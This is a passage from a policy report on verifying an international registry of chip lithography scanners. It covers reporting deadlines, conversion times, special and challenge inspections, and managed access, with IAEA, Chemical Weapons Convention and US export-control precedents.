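Under the IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, a state must send a special report "without delay" if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than the limit it set with the agency in a separate arrangement. It must also report if a container or building has changed unexpectedly so that someone could have removed material. In the United States, the NRC's *Special reports* rule requires the operator to telephone the regulator immediately when a loss exceeds the limit in its licence.

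Routine accounting reports are much slower. A state has 30 days from the end of the month to report a change in its inventory, so the IAEA might not hear until 30 April about something that happened on 1 March.

A scanner registry could require a special report when losses exceed a set limit or a seal is broken. For EUV and immersion tools the limit would be zero, so the state would report any loss. It would also report a broken floor seal, even if the scanner was still in its bay. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), special reports have no standard form. A standard form would work better for a scanner registry, because its staff would have dozens of i-line losses to compare each year. The form could ask for the machine's serial number, when someone last saw it running, who last serviced it, and what the owner thinks happened.

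### Records that the plant does not control

The inspectorate would then check the plant's account against other people's records. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest matching export papers with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's logs. For a scanner, the inspectorate would also want the maker's sales ledger, service records and scrap dealers' invoices.

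ASML could be the best source of information about a missing EUV tool. According to an internal ASML presentation, first reported by Bloomberg and described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, EUV scanners communicate continuously with the company, which can detect interruptions. If so, ASML could tell the inspectorate when the scanner lost contact, but could not tell from that alone whether someone had stolen it or a network cable had failed.

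Freight records should help too, especially with large tools. Intel's first high-NA EUV tool travelled in 250 crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, and a shipment of that size is hard to keep out of airline, haulier and customs records. But an i-line stepper can leave in one lorry, and if the buyer is in the same country there will be no customs entry.

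An old stepper may also be away from its bay for a good reason, such as refurbishment. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems* page, the company takes its PAS 5500 machines, which include i-line steppers, completely apart in Taiwan and the Netherlands before cleaning, repairing and rebuilding them. A call to the refurbisher might therefore resolve the case.

Matching records are convincing only if different people made them. If the same clerk wrote the seller's invoice and the shipping note, the inspectorate has one piece of evidence and should look for another.

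### Written questions and agreed visits

When the records do not explain the loss, the inspectorate has to ask the government for an explanation. INFCIRC/153 obliges a state to amplify or clarify any report at the IAEA's request, but the agreement itself sets no deadline for the reply. If the circumstances might lead to a special inspection, the two sides must consult "forthwith".

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has firmer deadlines. A state with doubts about another can ask the Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, to obtain an explanation. The council forwards the request within 24 hours, the other state has ten days to answer, and the council passes on the answer within another 24 hours, so one round takes at most 12 days. If the answer is inadequate, the first state can ask the council to seek more information, and the council can have a group of experts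 examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the first state can request a special session of the treaty's full membership.

States can also question each other directly under Article IX, and the reply must explain how the information provided resolves the matter. A scanner registry should copy this requirement. Otherwise a government could send 1,000 pages of shipping records and leave the inspectorate to work out from them where the machine went. Good questions would be narrow, such as who authorised the removal, which haulier collected the scanner and where it is now.

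Inspectors should follow up the answers with visits. On a routine inspection, IAEA staff may look at a nuclear plant's records and go to agreed points in the plant, but they need the state's agreement to go further. A scanner inspectorate would probably need the same agreement to enter a dealer's warehouse, a refurbisher's workshop or a scrapyard. An honest government has a strong reason to agree, because finding the machine usually ends the case. The inspectorate should record a refusal, but a refusal would not prove diversion, since the warehouse may hold other customers' secrets.

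### What evidence would close the case

Most explanations will be innocent, and owners should know in advance what they have to show. The table covers the five likeliest.

| Explanation | Evidence that would close the case | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapped | An inspector sees the destroyed optics, wafer stage and light source, and their numbers match the maker's list | The owner's disposal form |
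| Stripped for parts | Every main part turns up in a listed scanner, in sealed storage or destroyed | The empty frame with its data plate |
| Resold | An inspector or a live video check confirms the machine at the buyer's site, and the buyer registers it | A bill of sale |
| In storage | Staff open the crates, an inspector checks the numbers on the main parts, and a seal goes on afterwards | A warehouse receipt or a photograph of closed crates |
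| Mis-recorded | Papers from before the discovery show the mistake, and the maker confirms which machine the entry meant | A correction that the owner files after the discovery |

These standards are too strict for some i-line tools. If an owner scrapped a stepper six years ago, the metal has been melted down and nobody can inspect it. The inspectorate could instead accept two independent records, such as a scrap dealer's weighbridge ticket showing a plausible weight and a letter from the repair firm ending its service contract. The inspectorate would sometimes be wrong, but one i-line tool is only a twentieth of the assumed significant number. For an EUV tool, it should insist on seeing the machine or its remains.

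A mis-recorded machine also needs a corrected entry. In nuclear accounting, the state is responsible for correcting its own reports, and the IAEA records every change. A scanner registry should keep the old entry beside the new one, so that inspectors can see whether one owner's reported typing errors repeatedly involve immersion tools.

### How soon a stolen scanner could print

Inspectors know conversion times for plutonium and uranium. The equivalent for a scanner is the time from the start of dismantling to the first working chips. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, is a recent example for an EUV tool.

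Digitimes reported that the first parts of its machine reached an airport in Hokkaido on 14 December 2024, with the rest due by the end of the month. The company made its first EUV exposure on 1 April 2025. In mid-July, Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) reported that Rapidus had printed its first advanced circuitry on wafers the week before. With an assumed two weeks for dismantling and packing, the stages are:

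- dismantling and packing: 14 days (assumed)
- transport: 17 days
- reinstallation and testing, up to the first exposure: 91 days
- from the first exposure to the first prototype circuits: about 100 days

That gives 122 days to the first exposure and about 222 days to the first prototypes. Even then, Rapidus did not disclose how many working chips it had made.

Rapidus was unusually fast. According to TrendForce, its president said that nobody had previously made a successful exposure within three months of delivery. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* that a customer, almost certainly Intel, was already installing one of the newer high-NA machines on 23 July 2025. Intel finished its acceptance tests that December, according to van Gerven (2026) in *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*. If this was the same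 machine, installation and testing took more than four months.

A thief would probably need longer than either company, and might never succeed without ASML's engineers. Rapidus also had a new clean room, and it had connected more than 200 other tools by June 2025, according to DQ India's *Rapidus achieves significant milestone with prototyping of 2nm GAA transistors*. But a registry should assume, as the IAEA does, that everything except the missing tool is ready. It should also count only the time to the first exposure, because Rapidus spent the next 100 days developing a new manufacturing process, and a hidden plant might already have a proven one. Rounded down, this gives a conversion time of 120 days for an EUV tool.

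This estimate fails if the machine never moves. A plant could report a scanner as scrapped and build a wall around it. The plant would then need no time for dismantling, transport or reinstallation, and could start on the next batch of wafers immediately. Deadlines can't do much about this, so inspectors should search the building in the first week.

An i-line tool is simpler, and its conversion time is probably shorter. If it takes three days to dismantle, two to move, and 30 to reinstall and test, the total is 35 days, but all three figures are assumptions. Allowing more time for a machine that could be running sooner makes sense because a secret plant would still have to wait for an immersion or EUV tool to print the fine layers.

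### Fitting the deadlines together

A scanner may have been gone for some time before anyone notices, so the inspectorate cannot spend the whole conversion time on consultation:

days between counts + days of consultation + days for a special inspection ≤ conversion time

Counting EUV tools monthly would take up to 30 of the 120 days, leaving 45 for consultation and 45 for a special inspection. The counts could be done by video, with inspectors visiting some of the plants.

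Slower schedules would not leave enough time. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have parties update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. If inspectors counted EUV tools at that interval, only 30 days would remain for everything else. If they counted monthly and the treaty allowed the Chemical Weapons Convention's 60 days, 30 days would remain for an inspection. With an annual count, inspectors might not discover the theft until long after the machine was running.

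If ASML reported every lost connection within a day, the inspectorate would gain up to 29 days. But it shouldn't rely on these reports, because the 26 retired machines may not be connected.

Immersion tools need a separate estimate of installation time, preferably from ASML's records. They do not need the vacuum system of an EUV tool, so the inspectorate should assume they take less time to install until it has better evidence. If installation takes 60 days, monthly counts would leave 30 days for consultation and inspection together, and fortnightly counts would leave 46.

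### Two cases, day by day

Suppose an EUV tool and an i-line tool disappear from different plants. An inspector finds the EUV tool missing during a monthly count, and the owner finds the i-line tool missing during a yearly stocktake. The table counts days from each discovery, but the EUV thief may have started work 30 days before the inspector discovered the loss.

| Day | EUV tool | i-line tool |
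|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspector recounts every scanner, freezes outgoing machines and parts, and orders the plant to keep its logs | Owner photographs the bay and starts searching |
| 1 | State reports the loss; ASML sends its connection and service records | Owner calls sister plants, the repair firm and the last dealer |
| 2 | Inspectorate sends its first questions and asks customs offices and airlines for freight records | Search continues |
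| 7 | Inspectors have arrived and are searching the whole building, including adjoining rooms | Search continues |
| 12 | First answers due; visits to likely locations begin | Search continues |
| 14 | Second questions go out | Search continues |
| 24 | Second answers due | Search continues |
| 26 | Last questions go out | Search continues |
| 30 | Visits continue | Owner reports the loss if the machine is still missing; the state's running total rises by 0.05 |
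| 36 | Last answers due | Inspectorate has written to the owner and dealer |
| 45 | Inspectorate closes the case or seeks a special inspection | Inspectorate checks other owners' reported purchases |
| 66 | Special inspection, if needed | Answers due |
| 90 | The thief could be ready for a first exposure | Video check of any location named in the answers |
| 180 | – | Inspectorate closes the case or records it as unexplained |

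Suppose also that both managers blame a dealer. On day 1, ASML's records show that the EUV tool stopped sending data 19 days before the count and that nobody asked the company to help dismantle it. This makes the manager's explanation look very weak. The inspectorate doesn't have to wait for three rounds of answers, and could seek a special inspection as soon as the team has searched the plant.

In the i-line case, the dealer replies on day 50 that he sold the stepper to a technical college. Eight days later the college shows the machine on a live video call, and the number on the lens matches. The college registers it, the inspectorate closes the case, and the state's total falls by 0.05.

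If the i-line owner turned out to be missing an immersion tool as well, the case would move to the EUV timetable that day. The 180-day limit for i-line tools is there for good administration, because without it staff would probably keep putting off dull cases and witnesses would forget where the machines went.

### What a cheat could do with the time

Consultation warns the thief. On the figures above, an EUV thief who started just after a count would need 31 days to pack and move the scanner, so it could be almost at its destination by the next count. The 45 days of consultation would then give him time to unpack it, forge the paperwork and rehearse the witnesses. The deadlines are therefore too long to stop him from hiding the machine, though they may stop him from making chips.

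One response is to freeze movements from day 0. No scanner or main part could leave the owner's sites without the inspectorate's permission, and customs offices would hold any shipment that might contain the missing machine. If thefts are equally likely to start on any day between monthly counts, the average theft will have been under way for 15 days when someone notices. The machine would be packed and only just on its way, so a freeze could still catch it. An innocent owner might lose a sale, so the freeze should cover only outgoing equipment and should lapse after 45 days unless the inspectorate renews it.

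Somebody must be able to order the freeze quickly. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board of Governors can require a state to take essential and urgent action without delay, even during a dispute. A registry should give the head of the inspectorate the power to order a freeze for the first 45 days. Otherwise, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would have to agree to the freeze, and either the United States or China could block it.

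Preserving logs would probably help more often than a freeze, because logs are useful even after the machine has gone. The plant would have to keep its gate records, camera footage, electricity readings and service messages. The duty to keep some of these records must apply before any loss. A theft could be 30 days old at discovery and consultation could last another 45, so plants should keep camera footage for at least 75 days. The IAEA's agreement requires states to keep accounting records for at least five years, but the mistake at the Millstone power plant went unnoticed for 20 years. A scanner can work for decades, so owners should keep its custody records for as long as it is on the list.

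### Clocks that the state cannot stop

A government can also delay without openly refusing. The United States faced this problem with end-use checks, in which its officials visit foreign companies to see whether exported goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the checks and rates each result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unverified rating means that officials could not enter the site or could not establish what had happened to the goods.

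BIS can put a company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export American goods to that company. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted on 35 Entities*, a company can be listed if it cannot show officials the goods or prove what happened to them. The owner of a missing scanner would be in that position.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) clarified that a foreign government's sustained lack of cooperation could put a company on the Entity List, which can cut it off from American goods. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if officials cannot complete a check within 60 days of asking. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of adding it to the stricter Entity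 List.

The deadlines seem to have worked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes a BIS official who said that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the change. BIS completed more than 130 in the year after it. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during that year, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

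A registry could copy the automatic escalation but would need shorter periods, since two of 60 days would use up the whole conversion time of an EUV tool. The American rule can also punish a company for its government's behaviour, as Akin Gump points out. A treaty could avoid some of this unfairness because its obligations fall on the government. If the government needed more time, perhaps because a dealer abroad had not replied, the inspectorate could grant ten extra days in return for immediate access to the last known location. It should never suspend the deadline merely because talks were continuing.

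A case may stay open even after a prompt reply. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). They rated 38 as unfavourable (apparent violations) and 94 as unverified (doubtful cases). A scanner inspectorate should expect some of its cases to end unverified too.

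The inspectorate could miss its own deadlines too. BIS staff have ten days to submit a favourable result to a supervisor and five days to submit any other result. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong and found 99 still open after months or years. Officials had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. A supervisor partly blamed the case software, which could not alert anyone to overdue work. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

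In the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also found that staff had left supporting documents out of the central system for 111 of 157 checks. For seven, they could find no documents at all, not even the report of the visit. If a scanner inspectorate lost its photographs of the empty bay, it would struggle to justify a special inspection.

It could avoid the worst of this by escalating cases by default. On day 45, the case software would send every EUV case to the officials who request special inspections, unless a named person had closed it and attached the evidence.

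## When could inspectors demand a special inspection?

By day 45, the inspectorate must either close the case of a missing EUV tool or seek a special inspection, which would let its staff visit places the state hasn't already agreed to open. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties both provide for such inspections, but hardly anyone has used them, so a registry that copied either set of rules might gain a power it would hardly ever use.

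### The test in the nuclear agreement

INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to make a special inspection to check a state's own report of a loss. The agency can also make one if it considers the state's information "not adequate" for it to do its job, even after hearing the state's explanations and making routine inspections. An inspection counts as special if it exceeds the agreed amount of routine inspection or covers places or records that routine inspectors cannot see.

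The IAEA therefore doesn't have to show that anyone has diverted anything. If the same test applied to scanners, an explanation that nobody could confirm would justify a request, even if it might be true.

Getting access is harder. The agency must first consult the state, and paragraph 77 grants the extra access only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can put the question to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, and either side can ask for arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side has named nobody after 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint someone. The 30-day wait alone would use up two-thirds of the 45 days that the EUV timetable leaves for a special inspection.

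Paragraph 18 offers a faster route by letting the Board demand "essential and urgent" action even during a dispute. Under paragraph 19, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted anything. The Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to offer reassurance, but the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. The agreement does not allow inspectors to enter by force.

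### Romania and North Korea

Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) that the agency had attempted only two special inspections by November 2010. In the first case, Romania's new government asked the agency in May 1992 to investigate plutonium experiments that the Ceaușescu regime had never reported. The director general reported the results that September, and the case made no headlines.

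North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and inspectors set out to check the country's first declaration, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity, in a single run using a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

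Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes where staff had handled it. Separated plutonium slowly builds up americium, so samples with different amounts of americium come from batches of different ages. The analysis indicated that the plutonium had been separated in several runs rather than one. The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded as much as a full reactor core in 1989, and gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. The structures looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste.

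The waste would have helped show how much plutonium the plant had really produced, so the IAEA asked to visit both structures. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with the plant. In 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. The Board then used paragraph 18 for the first time to demand access. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which could not make North Korea comply either.

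Rosenthal and colleagues count this as a success for the inspectors, who had detected and reported the problem even though they never saw the waste. The IAEA's request was hard to dismiss because its measurements contradicted the declaration and it could name specific buildings to visit. It had less evidence in Iraq, where at least one government had suspected the Tarmiya enrichment site before the 1991 Gulf War. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence. A scanner inspectorate would often find an empty bay that contradicted the declaration, but it wouldn't know which building to ask to visit.

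### Syria, and the power nobody used

In 2007 Israel reportedly bombed a building at Deir al-Zour in Syria. The IAEA later found uranium particles there, and satellite images and purchasing records suggested that Syria had been building a reactor. Syria was reluctant to let the agency see relevant people, equipment and sites. Heinonen argued that the IAEA should demand a special inspection of Deir al-Zour and other places that might be connected with it. The agency didn't, and in June 2011 its Board reported Syria to the Security Council without a special inspection.

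In February 1992 the IAEA Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Heinonen says some people came to regard them as a good option in theory that nobody would ever need. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board may have meant either that violations would be rare or that the agency should exhaust every other option first. In practice, officials came to see requesting a special inspection as a confrontation, to be attempted only with a compelling case.

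North Korea's response probably strengthened that view. The state of the Syrian site may also have mattered, since the building had been gone for three years when Heinonen wrote, although he wanted access to other places too. South Korea and Libya had also failed to report nuclear activities, but they made special inspections unnecessary by giving inspectors all the access they asked for.

The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 had expected special inspections to be more routine than they became. In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion, Kratzer read out a statement by Japan's delegate at the talks. According to the delegate, inspectors who found discrepancies could inspect more thoroughly, then add more inspection points if that was not enough, and go anywhere at any time if doubts remained. Hooper later spent a couple of weeks with a veteran of the agency trying to learn why special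 inspections had never become an ordinary tool, and concluded that "there is no answer".

A scanner treaty could revive the idea of escalating in small steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that when findings about data centres are ambiguous, inspectors temporarily take more random samples and then let more people examine the declarations directly. A government might take less offence at a special inspection if inspectors had already increased their checks at the company's other plants, because the inspection would be one more step in a familiar process.

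### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member government, rather than the inspectorate, can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The head of the inspectorate checks that the request is in order and sends a team, giving the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them decline to stop it.

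The inspected state can still cause delay by disputing the boundary of the site, but under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* it must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours to do their work. Even if the state uses every hour, the inspection ends within eight and a half days of the notice (12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours). Preliminary findings are due 72 hours after the team gets home, so the whole process would fit easily into 45 days.

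No government had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Even if the threat of inspection deterred violations, that can't explain why governments that accused others of violations didn't request inspections. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of an expert workshop edited by Tucker (2002), reports that in the convention's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba accused the United States.

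Tucker suggests other reasons for not requesting an inspection. A request might expose an intelligence source, and the accused state might retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own. Inspectors were also unlikely to find a "smoking gun", and a badly run first inspection could discredit the treaty. Governments have sometimes preferred other means. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

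Fear of retaliation would probably be even stronger with chip plants, because the United States and China both have factories they would not want the other to tour. But governments would often have less need to reveal intelligence sources, because when an inspector finds an empty bay during a routine count, the inspectorate already has its own evidence.

### What the 2025 draft would allow

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Article X of the draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consensus of the two-member Executive Council. The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections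 a year in each party's territory.

A missing scanner might not meet the draft's test. The draft defines dangerous AI activities by reference to several of its articles, including the one on chip production, so an unauthorised transfer of a tool for making AI chips should qualify. But an empty bay shows only that the machine is gone, and the owner might say he sold it to a maker of car chips. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues has a similar gap. It would allow challenge inspections at facilities suspected of exceeding computing limits, but a hidden chip plant might not yet have supplied any such facility. A registry treaty should state that an unexplained loss of an EUV or immersion tool is sufficient grounds for a special inspection.

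The consensus requirement is a bigger problem because China and the United States can each block an inspection when the missing machine is on their own territory. Both governments must agree before inspectors can enter a suspected site in any other country, so an ally of either has some protection too.

The inspected party also has to approve the inspectors. The draft's technical body would help keep lists of people acceptable to each party, so inspectors could be approved in advance. Without such a list, 24 hours would leave little time to agree on a team, and a government that wanted to delay could object to every name. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the inspectorate picks the team and leaves out nationals of both the accuser and the accused.

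A serious argument for the veto is that negotiators who insisted on inspections without one might end up with no treaty. Scher and colleagues designed the council to reflect where power over AI lies, and a treaty without the United States or China would achieve little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control during the Cold War, and that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on INFCIRC/153.

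Under the draft, both governments would also keep using their own intelligence services, and each would notice if the other blocked an inspection. But a veto doesn't reveal where the scanner is. The rule is weakest in the two countries that could refuse an inspection, and many of the most important machines are there.

### Starting by default

The alternative is to let an inspection proceed unless the council votes to stop it. How well this works depends on the council's size. The table assumes that the accuser and the accused both have seats but cannot vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that a majority means a majority of all members.

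| Council members | Members who may vote | Votes to stop by simple majority | Votes to stop by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 (impossible) | 2 (impossible) |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 (impossible) |
| 15 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| 41 | 39 | 21 | 31 |

In the draft's two-member council, nobody would be left to vote when one member accused the other, so every request would go ahead, including malicious ones. The three-quarters rule has the same effect in any council with fewer than eight members. A simple majority would suit a council of seven better. For a council of two, the treaty would need a separate panel, perhaps seven governments outside the dispute, that could stop abusive requests.

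If the council's only members were the United States and China, and each could vote even when it was the accuser or the accused, stopping an inspection would take both votes. An American request to inspect a Chinese plant would then proceed unless the United States changed its mind. But if Japan made the request, the United States and China could agree to stop it, perhaps in exchange for a similar favour later.

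Consensus becomes harder to reach as a council grows. Suppose that each of seven members independently has a 10 percent chance of opposing a request, for reasons such as trade or friendship with the accused. Under the consensus rule, where one objection is enough to block an inspection, 52 percent of requests (1 − 0.9^7) would fail. If blocking took four votes, only about 0.3 percent would fail. Allies tend to vote together, so the actual difference between the two rules would be smaller, but adding members to the draft's council would still make inspections less likely.

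The main objection to starting inspections by default is that a rival government could harass a chip plant with repeated requests, either to learn its trade secrets or to disrupt production. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year would contain the damage, but a friend of the accused state could use up all 20 on harmless sites early in the year. Inspections that follow from a registry discrepancy should therefore not count towards the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request.

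### Which discrepancies should trigger a request

The simplest way to overcome the reluctance Heinonen describes is to make some requests automatic. The head of the inspectorate would have to send a request once a listed condition was met, though a majority of the council or panel could stop it. No official would have to decide that a government looked guilty, and a government that received a request would know that any other government would have received one under the same condition.

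| Discrepancy | Request |
|---|---|
| EUV tool, working or retired, still unexplained on day 45 | Automatic |
| Immersion tool still unexplained when its consultation period ends | Automatic |
| A dummy in place of an EUV or immersion tool | Automatic, at once |
| EUV or immersion tool without its main optics, which nobody can trace | Automatic |
| State refuses a visit to the last known location of an EUV or immersion tool | Automatic |
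| i-line losses that bring a state's running total to one | Judgement |
| Machine found at another site after a gap that its owner cannot explain | Judgement |
| Serial number that does not match, with some support in the maker's records | Judgement |
| Alleged machine that was never in the registry | Judgement |

"Unexplained" needs a fixed meaning, or every case will turn into an argument about whether the information is adequate. The registry's rules could treat information as inadequate if the state misses the deadline for supplying the evidence required to close that type of case.

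The i-line losses require judgement because careless paperwork alone could produce them in a country with many old machines. Inspectors should look first at whether the losses cluster around a few owners. An allegation about an unlisted machine also requires judgement, because there is no registry entry for it to contradict. Its value depends on who makes it and whether they can name a place.

Automatic requests should be rare. If consultation resolves nine out of ten clerical gaps and none of the diversions, the invented rates used earlier leave this many cases a year (clerical gaps / 10 + diversions):

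- EUV: 0.3 / 10 + 0.02 = 0.05
- immersion: 4 / 10 + 0.08 = 0.48

Inspectors would request about one special inspection every two years worldwide, and about one in five would concern a real diversion. The other four would embarrass an owner who had merely lost track of a machine. That rate is tolerable if everyone understands that a request is not an accusation, but not if each request causes a diplomatic crisis.

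A cheat could also use a fixed list of triggers to learn what to avoid. He could admit inspectors to an empty warehouse to escape the rule on refused visits, or produce forged evidence on day 44. The inspectorate should therefore keep the right to request an inspection in any case it finds suspicious, as the IAEA can.

### Where inspectors would go

The search should start in the plant where the machine went missing. At Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, the IAEA regularly inspected three declared facilities but had no routine right to enter the other buildings on the site, where Iraq carried out secret nuclear work. States later negotiated an additional protocol that gave inspectors access to every building on a declared site. If a scanner treaty included that right from the start, inspectors could search the whole plant in the first week and would need special inspections only for other places.

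A special inspection could cover the dealer's warehouse, the haulier's depot, and any plant that owns the other equipment needed to use the machine. A challenge request under the Chemical Weapons Convention specifies one site, with map coordinates, which would suit a suspected factory better than a machine in transit. A registry should let one special inspection extend to new sites as evidence emerges, so that if the dealer's papers point to a second warehouse, inspectors can go there the same day.

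No inspectorate has searched a chip plant for a hidden scanner, so inspectors would have to infer what to look for from how the machines work. An EUV tool is about as big as a bus and needs a strong floor, a crane for servicing, a hydrogen supply and a powerful laser, which usually sits on the floor below. An immersion tool needs very pure water and special laser gases. Both tools normally stand beside a machine that coats and develops the wafers. A room with these connections but no scanner is suspicious, and so is a wall that isn't on the building's drawings.

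Swipe samples would help less than they did in North Korea. An EUV tool makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, but ordinary electronics solder also contains tin, so a trace of tin would prove little.

Delay matters most for small machines. If an EUV tool takes 14 days to dismantle, a state that used the full 108 hours before admitting inspectors would not have time to remove it, but it could remove an i-line tool that takes three days. The draft's 24-hour limit would be better for both kinds of tool and would also leave less time to disguise a room.

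Inspectors also need to monitor the exits. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the inspected state to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the team can inspect vehicles once it reaches the site. However, people leaving and their private cars are exempt. A scanner wouldn't fit in a car, but a standard wafer carrier would, and one carrier could hold the 13 wafers needed for 390 H100-equivalents. The draft's broader right to search people and vehicles would suit a chip plant better.

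### Protecting a chip plant's secrets

A plant would want to hide its process settings, its customers' chip designs, its yields, and perhaps the order in which wafers move between machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles such concerns through managed access, which lets the inspected state conceal things unrelated to the accusation. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off screens, limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, and ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it conceals is innocent.

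British officials tested this in practice inspections of their own government's sites. They concluded, in the proceedings edited by Tucker, that some form of access is possible in any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful. The exercises used small teams, and a real inspection of a large industrial site might need many more people.

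Most of these methods would work in a chip plant:

- Staff could blank the screens that show process settings and cover the labels on wafer carriers.
- Inspectors could compare a scanner's serial number with the registry on a device that shows only whether it matches.
- For a test exposure, the inspectorate could bring its own simple pattern, so that nobody had to reveal a customer's design.
- The plant could lend inspectors clean-room suits and a camera, and check the photographs for secrets before they left.

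The last of these needs a safeguard, because a plant's operator could delete a relevant photograph. Both sides could seal a full copy and keep it at the site in case of a dispute.

Random selection is less useful for finding a single hidden scanner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting data-centre inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, which makes sense when inspectors want to know whether someone has tampered with many of them. But if a scanner is hidden in one of a building's 20 rooms and inspectors may enter five at random, they have only a 25 percent chance of choosing the right one.

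A better approach would let inspectors look into every room from the doorway, with the equipment under covers, and measure the covers. An EUV tool can't fit under a cover made for an etching machine, so inspectors could rule out most rooms without seeing any secrets. They would then ask staff to partly lift each cover large enough to hide the missing machine. This would take longer for an i-line tool, because many other machines in the plant are about the same size.

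The inspectors' nationality would be sensitive. Few people know scanners well enough to recognise a disguised one, and many of them have worked for ASML, its rivals or large chipmakers. A rule excluding citizens of the accusing and accused states would still admit a competitor's former engineer from a third country. The inspectorate could hire specialists permanently and bar them from working for chip companies for some years after they leave, though it would have to pay them well.

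A plant could also abuse managed access by declaring the suspicious room a trade secret. The convention forbids states from using these protections to hide a violation, but inspectors can't tell what a covered object is without seeing it. If the plant refuses to uncover something large enough to be the missing machine and offers no other proof that it isn't, the inspectors should report that they could not rule that room out.

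## What follows if the machine is never found?

Inspectors may search every room they can enter and still not find the scanner. The inspectorate then has to report a finding, and the wording of that finding could affect how other governments treat the state for years. It can report the scanner as unaccounted for without saying who took it or why, as the IAEA can with nuclear material.

### Four possible findings

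No treaty defines findings for missing scanners. This table adapts nuclear practice to suggest four.

| Finding | Basis | Who makes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | The evidence meets the standard for that type of case | A case officer, with a second signature | The case closes and staff correct the registry |
| Unexplained, below the threshold | The machine is missing, but the state's running total is under one | The inspectorate | The loss stays in the total |
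| Unresolved and significant | The total has reached one, and neither consultation nor a special inspection has explained the loss | The head of the inspectorate, who reports to every party | Compensating measures |
| Non-compliance | The state broke a specific duty | The Executive Council or an independent panel of governments | Stronger measures, including sanctions |

A finding of non-compliance accuses a government of breaking the treaty, so that finding should come from other governments. The inspectorate's staff should make the other findings, which are questions of evidence. The nuclear system divides the work in much the same way. IAEA staff report what they could and could not verify, and according to the agency's glossary, Article XII of its statute covers what the Board of Governors may do about possible non-compliance.

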